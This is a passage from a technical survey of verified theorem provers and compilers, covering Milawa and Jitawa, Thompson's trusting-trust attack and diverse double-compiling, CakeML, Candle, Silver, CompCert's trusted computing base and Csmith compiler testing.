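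Those crashes point to a large component below the kernel, the Common Lisp system that runs it. The source code of such a system is typically 15 to 50 MB, and a fault anywhere in it could make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. In *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, Myreen and Davis replaced the Common Lisp system with Jitawa, a much smaller Lisp system that they proved correct in HOL4. Myreen's earlier verified Lisp was too slow, and its 32-bit design could not hold Milawa's proofs.

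Jitawa reads an expression, evaluates it and prints the result. A 400-line specification in HOL4 describes how it should do this, without mentioning processors or memory. A separate model describes what x86 instructions do to a processor's registers and memory. The correctness theorem connects the two: if the machine starts with enough memory and runs Jitawa's code, it either produces the results the specification requires or stops with an error message.

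Milawa receives new checkers while it is running, so Jitawa has to compile them to machine code during the run. Its compiler breaks each function into simple stack operations, such as removing the top item, and each operation has a fixed encoding as x86 instructions. The encoding for removing the top item is seven bytes long; it loads the next item into a register and adjusts the stack position. To run a compiled function, Jitawa just jumps to its first byte. Myreen and Davis proved that the instructions for each operation have the intended effect on Lisp data and leave the rest of memory correctly organised. They produced much of Jitawa's remaining machine code, including the compiler, with a tool that translates functions from HOL4 and proves each translation correct.

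The verified code came to 7,500 lines in 2011 and 8,200 by 2015. Milawa's proofs went into a single 4 GB file for Jitawa. Clozure Common Lisp, a conventional system, checked the file in 16 hours, while Jitawa took roughly five days, about eight times as long. At that stage only an informal argument connected Jitawa to Milawa's kernel.

### Proving the logic and the kernel sound

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) supplied the missing proofs in HOL4. Davis and Myreen defined a Milawa formula as true if it holds for every choice of values for its variables. They then showed that each of the logic's 13 rules derives only true formulas from true formulas. Because HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic, they could do this without the extra axiom that Harrison needed to prove HOL consistent. They also had to show that users' definitions are harmless, so they proved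 that for every recursive definition the kernel accepts, the user's proof that the function finishes guarantees that a function with that definition exists.

Davis and Myreen next proved that the kernel's source code follows the logic. A tool translated the Lisp code into HOL functions and proved that both versions compute the same results. They then showed that after every command, each recorded theorem still follows from the logic's rules and the checker in use still accepts only formulas that do. The switch command preserves these properties because it requires a fidelity claim for the new checker. The proof therefore covers every checker a user could ever install.

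Published figures for the kernel's size differ. Davis and Myreen give 1,700 lines in their abstract and in their description of the kernel, but 2,000 where they discuss verifying it. Myreen and Davis's 2011 paper gives 2,000 lines of Common Lisp, and the slides for their 2011 talk of the same title give 2,000 lines including the 800-line checker. The lower figure leaves out 300 lines that the kernel needs only on an ordinary Common Lisp system, which may explain part of the difference.

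The verification uncovered two small bugs, neither of which seems to let anyone prove a false statement. One was an omission from the kernel's initial table of functions. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists, which could have caused unpredictable behaviour on a Common Lisp system. Both bugs appear in the printed dissertation, and careful readers had missed them, even though Davis had written the kernel to be simple enough to check by reading.

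### The final theorem and its conditions

The HOL4 proofs combine into one theorem about the running machine. It assumes that:

- the processor behaves as the x86 model describes;
- Jitawa's machine code is in memory, with enough space allocated, and the processor starts at its first instruction;
- the input consists of the kernel's source code followed by a call to its main function with the user's commands;
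- the external routines for reading and writing text work as described.

Under these conditions, whatever commands the user gives, the run eventually ends with either an error message or the word SUCCESS. If it ends with SUCCESS, every formula that the output presents as a theorem is true.

The theorem allows Jitawa to stop with an error, whether because a proof is wrong, memory has run out, or a number has reached 2³⁰. Even a useless version that always stopped with an error would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen ruled that out by running Milawa's complete set of proofs on Jitawa without an error. The theorem also doesn't cover the output of a run that ends in an error, so a reader should not rely on a printed theorem until SUCCESS appears.

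The original kernel printed only the names of accepted theorems, which would have made a guarantee about its output nearly meaningless. Davis and Myreen added a command that prints a formula if the kernel has already accepted it. Functions defined in Milawa's logic cannot print, so a user cannot install a checker that forges this output.

### What people still have to trust

All of this depends on HOL4 having checked the proofs correctly. Davis and Myreen think HOL4 could have a bug, but consider one more likely in the software it runs on, such as its language runtime or the operating system. The x86 model, which covers only the instructions Jitawa uses, could also be wrong. Its 32-bit predecessor was tested extensively against real processors, but the 64-bit version had fewer tests.

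About 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly, all unverified, allocate memory and start Jitawa. Standard C routines read the input and write the output. The proof assumes, for example, that the reading routine delivers characters in order and returns nothing only when the input is empty. The operating system also has to keep other programs out of Jitawa's memory, and the processor has to work correctly.

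Davis and Myreen reply that a skeptic could raise most of these objections against any simple checker that rechecks stored proofs, since it also needs an operating system, a runtime and a processor. That is a fair reply about those lower layers, but a Level 11 proof is much harder to recheck independently than a stored proof in primitive steps. A skeptic would have to either write a checker that reproduces Milawa's whole prover or accept the chain of fidelity proofs.

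Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years, and Davis and Myreen expected mainstream provers to be considerably harder to verify because they have larger kernels, stronger logics or more elaborate runtimes. The later CakeML project reused some of Davis and Myreen's tools to work on verifying such a prover.

People also have to understand the theorem that Milawa prints. In its logic, a − b is 0 whenever b is at least as large as a, and addition treats anything that is not a number as 0. So Milawa can prove that a − b is never negative, which is not true of ordinary subtraction.

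## CakeML and Candle: a compiler compiled inside a theorem prover

Davis and Myreen's theorem about Milawa covers the machine code because they also proved the underlying Lisp system correct. Most verified programs are translated into machine code by an ordinary compiler. Reading that compiler's source code, or even proving it correct, does not rule out a fault in the executable that people run. CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, grew out of an effort to close such gaps between the code that is proved correct and the code that runs.

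### A fault that leaves no trace in the source

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. They build each new version by compiling its source with the old version's binary, the machine-code file that the computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a binary can pass behavior on to the next one even after that behavior has been removed from the source.

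Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want "\v" to stand for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The old compiler rejects "\v", so they write the number 11 in the new compiler's source and compile it with the old one. The resulting binary translates "\v" as 11. They can now replace the 11 in the source with "\v", and the compiler still works. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new binary gets it from the one before.

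An attacker can use the same mechanism. Thompson added two pieces of code to a C compiler. When the compiler compiled the Unix login program, the first piece inserted a secret password that would open any account. When it compiled its own source, the second piece inserted both pieces again. After compiling this version once and installing it, Thompson could delete both additions from the source, and every later compiler binary would still contain them.

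*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. The attack also altered the disassembler, which displays machine code, to hide the inserted instructions. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking "will protect you from using untrusted code", and pointed out that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could hide the same kind of fault.

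### Compiling the compiler twice

One remedy needs no proof about the compiler. Henry Spencer suggested it in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out its assumptions and tested it. Suppose A is a suspect compiler binary, s is its supposed source, and D is a compiler of different origin. Write c(s, X) for the binary that results from compiling s with X. The test has three steps:

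1. Compute B₁ = c(s, D).
2. Compute B₂ = c(s, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

If D translates s correctly, B₁ is a working version of the compiler that s describes. Its instructions will differ from A's because D generates code differently from the compiler that built A. But B₁ and an uncorrupted A implement the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If A's developers built it by compiling s with an earlier copy of A, an uncorrupted A compiles s into a copy of itself, and B₂ should match A exactly. If A carries Thompson's fault, it contains instructions that B₂ lacks. If the developers instead built A with an older version whose source differs from s, step 1 uses that older source.

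Wheeler recommends first checking that A can reproduce itself from s. The check often fails for innocent reasons, such as incomplete records of how the developers built A. Wheeler applied the full method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate Thompson-style fault.

The conclusion holds only if D, the computer it runs on and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect these particular compilations. D may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect them. D must also interpret every language feature in s as s requires, and the compiler that s describes must always give the same output for the same input. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt D as well as A.

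A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If s contains an attack or an ordinary bug, A and B₂ both contain it and still match, so someone has to examine the source separately. A proof relating the binary to a mathematical definition of the programming language would also catch accidental bugs.

### From a function in HOL4 to proved machine code

CakeML is based on a large subset of Standard ML, the language HOL4 is written in. Myreen (2021) recalls in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that the project began around 2012 as a reaction to a common practice. Developers would define functions in a proof assistant, prove them correct, and then use an unverified tool to turn them into code in a language such as OCaml, so no theorem connected the code to the functions. CakeML replaces the unverified tool with two steps, each with a proof.

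Suppose a developer uses HOL4 to define max(a, b), the earlier function that returns the larger of two numbers. The translator that Kumar and colleagues used on their kernel produces CakeML code for it and proves that, given the CakeML representations of a and b, the code returns the representation of max(a, b). As with a tactic, a bug in the translator should only make a proof fail. CakeML's integers have no size limit, and the compiled code switches to multi-word arithmetic when a number doesn't fit in one machine word, so the wrap-round error from the earlier example cannot occur.

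The second step is compilation. The CakeML compiler is itself a function in HOL4, and HOL4 can evaluate it on a particular program by applying its defining equations, with every step passing through the proof kernel. The result is a theorem of the form

compile(program) = machine code,

where the right-hand side is an actual list of bytes. A general theorem, proved once, shows that compile preserves a program's behaviour. Together, these theorems carry any property of the original program's behaviour down to the bytes. Myreen regards this transfer as complete only when the final theorem does not mention the compiler at all. Anyone relying on the result can then ignore the compiler's definition and read only the property and the model of the processor.

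Because compile is an ordinary HOL4 function, the developers can apply both steps to the compiler itself. The translator turns it into a CakeML program, compile_prog, and HOL4 evaluates

compile(compile_prog) = machine code.

These bytes are a compiler that runs outside HOL4, and they come with a theorem about exactly those bytes. No earlier CakeML binary helped to produce them, so they cannot inherit a hidden fault from one. Thompson's attack is still possible through the ML system that HOL4 runs on, because that system was itself built with a compiler. A fault planted there could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem, though it would have to do far more than recognise a login program.

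*The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the process takes about 9 hours for translation and another 24 to 30 hours for evaluation inside HOL4. To save time, register allocation, which assigns a program's variables to the processor's few fast storage slots, is done partly outside the logic. Finding a good assignment takes a lot of computation, but checking that no two variables interfere is much easier. An ordinary program therefore proposes an assignment, and a verified function inside HOL4 checks it, which is an example of translation validation. If the check fails, the compiler falls back on a verified allocator. The final theorem needs no extra assumption about the outside program.

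### What the compiler theorem covers

Kanabar (2023) counted only two general-purpose compilers with proofs covering the whole path from source to machine code, before adding a third. The two were CakeML and CompCert, which compiles a language close to C. CakeML's theorem compares behaviours, which record a program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs forever or fails. A program fails when it reaches an operation that the language leaves undefined, such as applying a number as if it were a function. The developers proved that the type checker rejects every program that could fail.

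Write S(p) for the set of possible behaviours of source program p, and M(b) for those of machine code b. The theorem has roughly this form:

if compile(p) = b and no behaviour in S(p) is a failure, then M(b) ⊆ S(p) ∪ E(p).

The set E(p) contains the behaviours that match one in S(p) up to some point and then stop with an out-of-memory error. The compiled program may therefore stop early, but its output up to then is what the source program would have produced.

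Some allowance of this kind is hard to avoid, because CakeML's numbers and lists can grow without limit but a computer's memory is finite. When Tan and colleagues gave their 16 benchmark programs only 10 MB of memory for data, three ran out. The theorem would also hold for a compiler that only produced programs that stopped immediately with an out-of-memory error. Tan and colleagues rely on simple experiments to show that their compiler does not do this, much as Davis and Myreen ran Milawa's proofs on Jitawa. Myreen calls the allowance an "irritating get-out clause". Later work on the project lets users prove a limit on a particular program's memory use, which rules out the early stop for that program.

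The theorem also requires the machine to start with the code in the right place and its memory arranged as CakeML expects. Code outside CakeML, which handles input and output, must leave CakeML's memory alone and behave as the model describes.

To make the proof manageable, the developers split compilation into small steps. Each intermediate language is defined by an interpreter written in HOL4. For each step, they prove that if the program before the step produces some result, the program after it produces a matching one. The 2019 version had 12 intermediate languages. According to CakeML's website, the current one has eight and generates code for six kinds of processor: x86-64, ARMv8, 32-bit ARM, MIPS, RISC-V and Silver, which the project designed.

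Tan and colleagues designed the compiler around its proof from the start. They think verifying a compiler written without verification in mind would take a prohibitive amount of work. Their approach makes the compiled code moderately slower. Myreen puts its speed in the same range as that of code from several established ML compilers, but in the 2019 tests it was much slower than the best of them on programs that use very large numbers.

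Developers can use CakeML in two ways, which give different levels of assurance. Compiling a program inside HOL4 produces a theorem about its exact machine code. Compiling with the standalone compiler is much faster, and a theorem shows that, unless this compiler runs out of memory, its output matches that of the compiler function defined in HOL4. Tan and colleagues did not prove that the output file behaves like its source once linked and loaded, because they had no mathematical description of linking and loading and saw little to gain without one.

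### Candle: from a verified kernel to a verified proof assistant

The proof by Kumar and colleagues covered only the kernel, not the scripts that users run alongside it. HOL Light depends on OCaml to stop those scripts from forging theorems, but Hales mentions that a program can use "object magic" to bypass OCaml's type system. Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and its proof covers the whole system, including any code users type in. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes the proof in three parts.

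The first part shows that users' code cannot forge theorems. CakeML's definition keeps almost no type information while a program runs, so the developers could not rely on the type system alone. They defined a value as safe if every formula in it is well formed and every theorem in it has a derivation in HOL. They defined code as safe if it never builds such objects directly and never writes to an output channel reserved for the kernel. They proved that safe code, starting from safe values, produces only safe values. Most operations copy or rearrange existing values, so the main case to prove was a call to a kernel function, where the developers could use the earlier proofs by Kumar and colleagues.

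Those earlier proofs apply only if the function receives the right kind of argument, such as a formula for the function ASSUME. The developers added a line to ASSUME that inspects its argument and discards the result. Under CakeML's definition, a run fails if the argument inspected by this line is not a formula, and a separate proof shows that Candle never fails. The compiler later deletes the line because it has no effect, so the check adds no running time.

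The second part concerns interaction. Users of HOL Light type a command, look at the result and type another. Candle supports this by including the CakeML compiler, which checks the types in each command, compiles the command to machine code, places that code in the running program's memory and jumps to it. The developers proved only that this loop never fails, and did not specify what it should do with each command. A loop that misread commands would annoy users but could not create a false theorem, so users can supply their own unverified code for reading formulas and displaying results.

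In the third part, the developers compiled the whole system inside HOL4 and used the compiler theorem to transfer the result to the machine code.

They also had to decide what it means for a program to output only true theorems. A user can make Candle print any text, including "0 = 1" in the style of a theorem. Candle's kernel therefore has its own output channel and a printing function for it, print_thm. The function writes a theorem together with its context, which includes the definitions of the symbols in it. The format is hard to read, but it corresponds to exactly one theorem and context. The final result is that, if the machine starts correctly, then for every message on this channel there is a context and a statement such that

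- the message is the printed form of that context and statement, and
- the statement follows from the context by the rules of higher-order logic.

Kumar and colleagues had already proved these rules sound, under their condition about set theory, so each such statement is also valid. In *Candle*, the latest account, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) summarise the result as a guarantee that every exported fact is valid in higher-order logic.

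The context is an essential part of the message because a reader needs the definitions of a theorem's constants to know what the theorem means. Abrahamsson gives the example of the theorem "T", where HOL Light defines T to mean "true". On the kernel's channel, the theorem appears as a constant named T, followed by its definition.

Candle thus partly fixes the weakness that Pollack noticed in display routines, since the proof covers the printing function. But according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, print_thm by default writes to standard output, where all other text also appears. To separate the two, users have to edit a function in a C file and rebuild the system. Until they do, a script could print convincing imitations of print_thm's messages alongside the real ones. This matters to anyone checking a script from an author they do not trust, though hardly to someone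 checking their own proofs.

By 2022 Candle could run most of the scripts that HOL Light loads at start-up, though some needed changes because CakeML lacks a few OCaml features. Verification also made the kernel easier to extend safely. Designers of proof assistants often have to choose between calculating slowly through primitive steps and calculating quickly with code outside the kernel. Abrahamsson and Myreen added a fast calculation rule to Candle's kernel and proved it sound.

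### What people still have to trust

For Candle, the remaining trusted base includes:

- **HOL4 and the ML system that runs it.** They checked every proof about CakeML and Candle.
- **The definitions in the final theorem.** These include the rules of higher-order logic and the format of the kernel's messages.
- **The model of the processor's instructions.** If the model is wrong about an instruction, the theorem describes a different machine. For ARMv8, the project's publications include a 2022 paper on connecting the compiler proof to an authoritative specification of the instruction set.
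- **Foreign-function code.** This is the unverified C code that connects CakeML programs to the operating system. It carries every message from Candle's kernel to the outside.
- **Linking and start-up.** Building Candle requires a C compiler. The theorem begins when the machine code is already in memory and the processor is about to execute its first instruction.
- **The operating system and the hardware.**

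The CakeML compiler is not on this list, although it is by far the most complicated program involved, because the developers ran it inside HOL4. As a result, the final theorem is about machine code, so the definition of the CakeML language is not on the list either. Both must be trusted again when people reason about CakeML source code and then compile it with the standalone binary.

CakeML still relies on two ordinary compilers, the C compiler and whichever one built the ML system under HOL4. Either could contain a fault like Thompson's. Diverse double-compiling can test them, so it complements CakeML's proofs.

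### Silver: extending the proof into the processor

The CakeML developers also tried to extend their proofs below machine code. Andreas Lööw defined a small processor, Silver, as functions in HOL4 and proved that it implements its instruction set correctly. A tool then translated these functions into Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and proved the translation correct, much as the CakeML translator does for software. Anthony Fox added Silver's instruction set as a compiler target, and other developers verified a minimal file system in Silver machine code to use in place of an operating system.

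Myreen describes the result as a series of theorems connecting a program's specification to the Verilog description of the processor that executes it. Lööw later verified a compiler from a subset of Verilog to netlists for FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. A netlist lists a circuit's components and their connections. People still have to trust the definition of Verilog or of netlists, the tools that configure the chip, and the chip itself.

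CakeML calls Silver a proof-of-concept processor, and few people will run their software on one. Carneiro explains that a proof about logic gates is harder to share because it holds for only one chip design, whereas a proof about x86-64 machine code is useful to anyone with an x86-64 processor. Checking a gate-level proof also requires access to the chip's design, which most manufacturers of consumer chips keep secret. *Metamath Zero* therefore stops at machine code.

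### Why the loop is still open

Candle is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, the logic used in the proofs about Candle, so it could in principle check those proofs. Nobody appears to have done this. In November 2026, Candle's page still described its verification as done in HOL4, and none of the titles on CakeML's publication list mentioned repeating the proofs in Candle.

The obstacles are mostly practical. HOL4's proof scripts use HOL4's own libraries and tactics, while Candle runs scripts for HOL Light. Someone would have to rewrite a very large body of proofs, or record their primitive steps and recheck those. OpenTheory is a format for such recordings, and Abrahamsson has built a checker for it that is verified down to machine code. But evaluating the compiler inside HOL4 already takes more than a day, and a record of every step would probably be enormous.

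Gödel's theorem does not prevent Candle from checking the proofs of its own correctness, because the machine-code theorem does not state that higher-order logic is consistent. If Candle accepted those proofs, people would no longer have to rely on HOL4 and its ML system alone. But Candle's result would add little if HOL4 had not already checked the proofs.

### Reusing the compiler for Dafny

Other languages can use CakeML's proofs by compiling to CakeML. One is Dafny, in which programmers write specifications next to their code and prove that the code meets them. Dafny normally translates a program into a language such as C# or Rust, whose compiler then produces the code that runs. No proof covers either step, and testers have found bugs in Dafny's compilers.

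In *Baking for Dafny*, Nezamabadi and Myreen (2025) describe a replacement they had begun to build in HOL4. Dafny first converts the program into a simpler intermediate form, which their code translates into CakeML. Some features need substitutes. CakeML has no loops, for example, so a loop becomes a function that calls itself, and an early exit from the loop becomes an exception. They aim to prove that the CakeML program gives the same result as the intermediate program whenever both start in matching states. CakeML's compiler theorem would then cover the translation from CakeML to machine code.

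In early 2025, they had proved this only for some simple expressions that combine two values. The conversion from Dafny to the intermediate form also remained in the trusted base. CakeML's publication list now includes a 2026 paper by Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, *Verified VCG and verified compiler for Dafny*. A VCG, or verification condition generator, turns a program and its specification into the logical statements to be proved. If it omits one, a wrong program can pass verification before it is compiled.

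## CompCert: a proved compiler that calls unproved code

Much of the software in aircraft and other critical systems is written in C. Engineers' verification tools usually examine the C source, so a compiler bug can invalidate the verification results. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. The compiled code runs about 10% slower than code produced by GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's first optimisation level. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced on its page that the compiler had been qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time that using a particular compiler had earned credit towards certifying critical avionics software.

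Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote most of CompCert as functions in Rocq and proved them correct there. Unlike CakeML's developers, who run their compiler inside HOL4, they use an unproved tool to convert these functions into OCaml, then combine the result with handwritten OCaml code. Some of that handwritten code affects the compiled program.

### What the theorem guarantees

As in CakeML's theorem, a behaviour records a program's input and output and how the run ends. It does not include running time or memory use. In CompCert, a program fails, or "goes wrong", when it performs an operation that C leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

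Write C(p) for the set of possible behaviours of a C program p, and A(q) for those of assembly code q. The main result in CompCert's *Module Complements* has this form:

if compile(p) = q, then for every b in A(q) there is a b′ in C(p) such that either b = b′, or b′ goes wrong after some input and output t, and b also begins with t.

If no behaviour in C(p) goes wrong, this reduces to

A(q) ⊆ C(p).

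The two sets need not be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for example, the compiler may choose which function is called first. If both functions print something, C(p) contains both orders, and the compiled program uses one. A developer who proves that every behaviour in C(p) is acceptable, and that none goes wrong, therefore knows the same about the compiled program.

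The guarantee is weaker for programs that go wrong. Suppose a program always prints "ready" and then reads beyond the end of an array. The compiled program will still print "ready", but after that it may do anything. It may carry on normally, for instance if the compiler deletes the read because the program never uses the value.

CompCert's definition of C also specifies what happens in some cases that the C standard leaves undefined, including signed integer overflow. A program can still be wrong under this definition. The earlier function that picks the larger of two numbers by testing whether a − b ≥ 0 returns the smaller one when the subtraction overflows, and the theorem guarantees that the compiled version does too.

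### How the proof fits together

According to CompCert's manual, compilation takes 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. A typical proof shows that for each step of the program version before the pass, the version after it can take matching steps with the same input and output.

This shows that the compiled program can behave as the source does, but the theorem also has to rule out any other behaviour. CompCert's *Module Compiler* does this using the fact that assembly code is deterministic. Given the same inputs, it always behaves the same way, so if it can match the source, it cannot do anything else. C is not deterministic, so the developers first fix one order of evaluation and prove separately that C allows it.

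### Untrusted proposals and proved checkers

For any pass, the developers can either prove the code correct or use translation validation, in which an unproved program proposes a result and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, shows that the combination is as trustworthy as a proved pass. In outline, it is

safe(p) = let q = propose(p) in (if check(p, q) then q else error).

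The developers need to prove only that whenever check(p, q) is true, q behaves like p. The proof does not depend on how "propose" finds its answer, so the proposer could be a heuristic, a commercial tool or an AI. The drawback is that a bad proposal stops compilation with an error, which the theorem allows because it covers only successful compilation.

Like CakeML, CompCert uses this method for register allocation, the choice of where to keep each variable. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at once. Leroy judged the standard search heuristic difficult to prove correct, and CompCert at first used a proved checker only to check the result of this search. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extended the checking to the whole pass, including "spilling", which moves values to memory when the registers are full. CompCert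 has used an allocator of this kind since version 2.0, released in 2013.

Suppose a function has three variables, x, y and z, and the processor has two registers, R1 and R2. By convention, x arrives in R1, y arrives in R2, and the function must leave its result in R1. Line 1 is the last to use y, so z can then be stored in R2, but not in R1, because line 2 still uses the original x.

| Line | Source | Good proposal | Bad proposal |
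|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z ← x + y | R2 ← R1 + R2 | R1 ← R1 + R2 |
| 2 | x ← z × x | R1 ← R2 × R1 | R1 ← R1 × R1 |
| 3 | return x | return R1 | return R1 |

If x is 2 and y is 3, the source and the good proposal return 10, while the bad proposal returns 25.

Rideau and Leroy's checker first confirms that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, apart from changes that register allocation may make, such as extra moves between registers. It then works backwards through the code, collecting equations that must hold between variables and registers. For the good proposal:

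- Before line 3, x = R1 must hold, because the function returns that value.
- Before line 2, z = R2 and x = R1 must hold, so that both versions multiply the same numbers.
- Before line 1, x = R1 and y = R2 must hold. Line 1 then gives z and R2 the same sum and leaves x and R1 unchanged.

The last two equations match the convention for how x and y arrive, so the checker accepts.

For the bad proposal, z = R1 and x = R1 must both hold before line 2. But line 1 overwrites R1 with the sum and leaves the source variable x unchanged. No equations before line 1 can guarantee that x = R1 afterwards, so the checker rejects the proposal.

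The checker was about 350 lines of code and needed 900 lines of proof. Proving the original register allocation and spilling passes, including the search heuristic, had taken more than 10,000 lines. On CompCert's test suite, the checker rejected no correct allocation, but it caught several mistakes in a new spilling method that Rideau and Leroy had written themselves. The checker added about 6% to compilation time.

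### The trusted base above the proved passes

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined what users of CompCert still have to trust. They covered the official releases and two extended versions, CompCert-KVX and CompCert-SSA, and used the projects' bug fixes to find where faults had occurred.

People have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq on average. Monniaux and Boulmé think such a bug is very unlikely to affect CompCert by accident, because it would have to let through a wrong optimisation that looked correct in the source and failed too rarely to show up in tests. Rocq also has options that switch off some of its safety checks, and a user who disables the check that functions finish can prove a contradiction. Rocq's separate checking program, coqchk, lists any uses of these options, and CompCert uses none of them.

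CompCert adds three general axioms to Rocq's logic: every statement is either true or false, two functions are equal if they agree on every input, and any two proofs of the same statement are equal. All three hold in a set-theoretic model of Rocq's core logic, so adding them does not introduce a contradiction.

The next item is extraction, which turns a function defined in Rocq into OCaml code. The extractor removes the parts that serve only as proofs, adjusts the types, renames some identifiers and prints the result. Rocq's types are richer than OCaml's, so the extractor sometimes has to insert "object magic", which bypasses OCaml's type system. A bug in the extractor could therefore produce code that is not type-safe or does not match the Rocq function. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extractor bug that could make CompCert miscompile a program, although they noted that few other large projects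 test the extractor.

The OCaml compiler and its runtime must also be correct. Compiling inside the logic, as CakeML does, avoids both the extractor and the OCaml compiler, but Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that it is safer. This approach relies on new models of machine instructions and of calls to outside code, which are hard to get right, whereas OCaml's users have tested its code generator heavily.

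### When an external function is not a function

To call OCaml code from Rocq, a developer declares a function as an axiom, giving its name and type, and tells the extractor which OCaml code to use for it. CompCert calls its register allocator this way.

Such a declaration can go wrong if it places too strong a condition on the value. A developer who means to declare a whole number below 10 but types "below 0" introduces a contradiction, because Rocq's whole numbers start at 0. Even the correct declaration may be false of the OCaml code, because the extractor discards the condition "below 10" and nothing stops the developer from supplying 11. CompCert avoids both problems by placing no conditions on what its external functions return.

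A declaration with no such promises still carries an assumption. Functions in Rocq are pure, meaning that they always return the same result for the same argument, but OCaml functions need not be. In Monniaux and Boulmé's example, a function f takes a dummy argument and returns a whole number. The OCaml code behind it adds 1 to a counter and returns the new value. The example then defines z as the result of testing whether

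f() = f().

In Rocq, the two sides are the same expression, so a short proof shows that z is true. When the extracted program runs, one call returns 1 and the other returns 2, so z is false. The theorem doesn't hold for the program because it is about a pure function, and the program calls an impure one. The proof kernel and the extractor both worked correctly, and the axiom is consistent with the logic, because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

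The same mistake could defeat a proved checker. Suppose a developer wrote the earlier "safe" function as

safe(p) = if check(p, propose(p)) then propose(p) else error.

Rocq treats this as equal to the original, so the same proof applies. But if "propose" is impure, the running program may check one answer and use another. CompCert's register allocator has a few global variables that can change, so it might return different allocations for the same function. Monniaux and Boulmé think CompCert is unlikely to call the allocator twice and go wrong because the results differ, but they say it is "not obvious that this cannot happen".

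CompCert-KVX handles some of its external functions more carefully. For these, it declares only that a call "may return" some value, so two calls may return different values and nobody can prove that z is true. This makes the proofs harder, and any code that calls such a function has to follow the same style. Using this style everywhere would mean rewriting a significant part of CompCert.

### From C text to processor

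CompCert's proof starts from a structured representation of the C program, which an outside preprocessor and several unproved steps produce from the source text. One of these steps, elaboration, simplifies the program and works out its types. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a program with two arrays named t, one of 3 bytes and one of 4. CompCert looked up the wrong t when calculating the size of another array, so it made that array 3 bytes long instead of 4.

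A developer who verifies C code with another tool also has to trust that the tool and CompCert give C the same meaning. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, has cited doubt about this as a reason to check the binary from an ordinary compiler instead of using CompCert.

At the other end, the proved passes produce a data structure that represents assembly instructions. Unproved OCaml code expands compound instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", into instructions that the processor has, and prints the result as text. Here Monniaux and Boulmé found most of the bugs:

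- CompCert printed some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third with the numbers in the wrong order.
- CompCert-KVX printed "nand" instructions as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit.
- On four kinds of processor, a faulty test for whether two registers were the same made CompCert generate wrong code for copying memory. The assembler and linker accepted it.

The Rocq model of these instructions had a related fault. It lists the registers that each compound instruction's expansion overwrites, and on several processors some lists were incomplete. This seems to have caused no wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting values in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept such values there, proved it correct, and still made the compiler generate wrong code.

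An outside assembler and linker then turn the text into an executable. Both belong to the trusted base, though AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool called Valex that compares the executable with CompCert's output for some processors.

The model of the processor can be wrong in subtler ways. The KVX processor has an instruction for reading memory that returns 0 if the address is invalid. At first, CompCert-KVX's model applied this rule to every address the C program had no right to read. But the processor checks only whether the address lies in a valid page of memory, and if so, it returns whatever is stored there. Until the developers corrected the model, someone could have proved an optimisation correct even though it relied on getting 0 where the processor could return something else.

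CompCert also models memory as unlimited, so its theorem, unlike CakeML's, doesn't need to allow for running out of memory. CompCert assumes that malloc, the C function that allocates memory, never fails. In principle, an optimisation could rely on this assumption to delete a program's check for malloc failing, though Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

None of the bugs they found was in the proved parts of CompCert, and none came from the extractor or from declaring external functions. They conclude that researchers pay too much attention to removing those two items from the trusted base, and that systematic tests of the printing code, and of the assembly model against real processors, would improve reliability more. That is good advice for developers who make honest mistakes, but the bug record gives less guidance about an author who searches for gaps, who could use an impure function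 deliberately.

### Testing CompCert with random programs

Monniaux and Boulmé's findings agree with those of a large experiment done a decade earlier. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their global variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

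The comparison works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, because compilers may legitimately disagree about any other program. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Csmith analyses each piece of code as it generates it and discards any that could make the program's meaning ambiguous or undefined. It also adds run-time checks, for example around arithmetic that might overflow.

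Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception at first. Version 1.6 compiled the following function incorrectly:

int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }

The expression "1 && x" is either 0 or 1. Both are greater than −1, so the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end.

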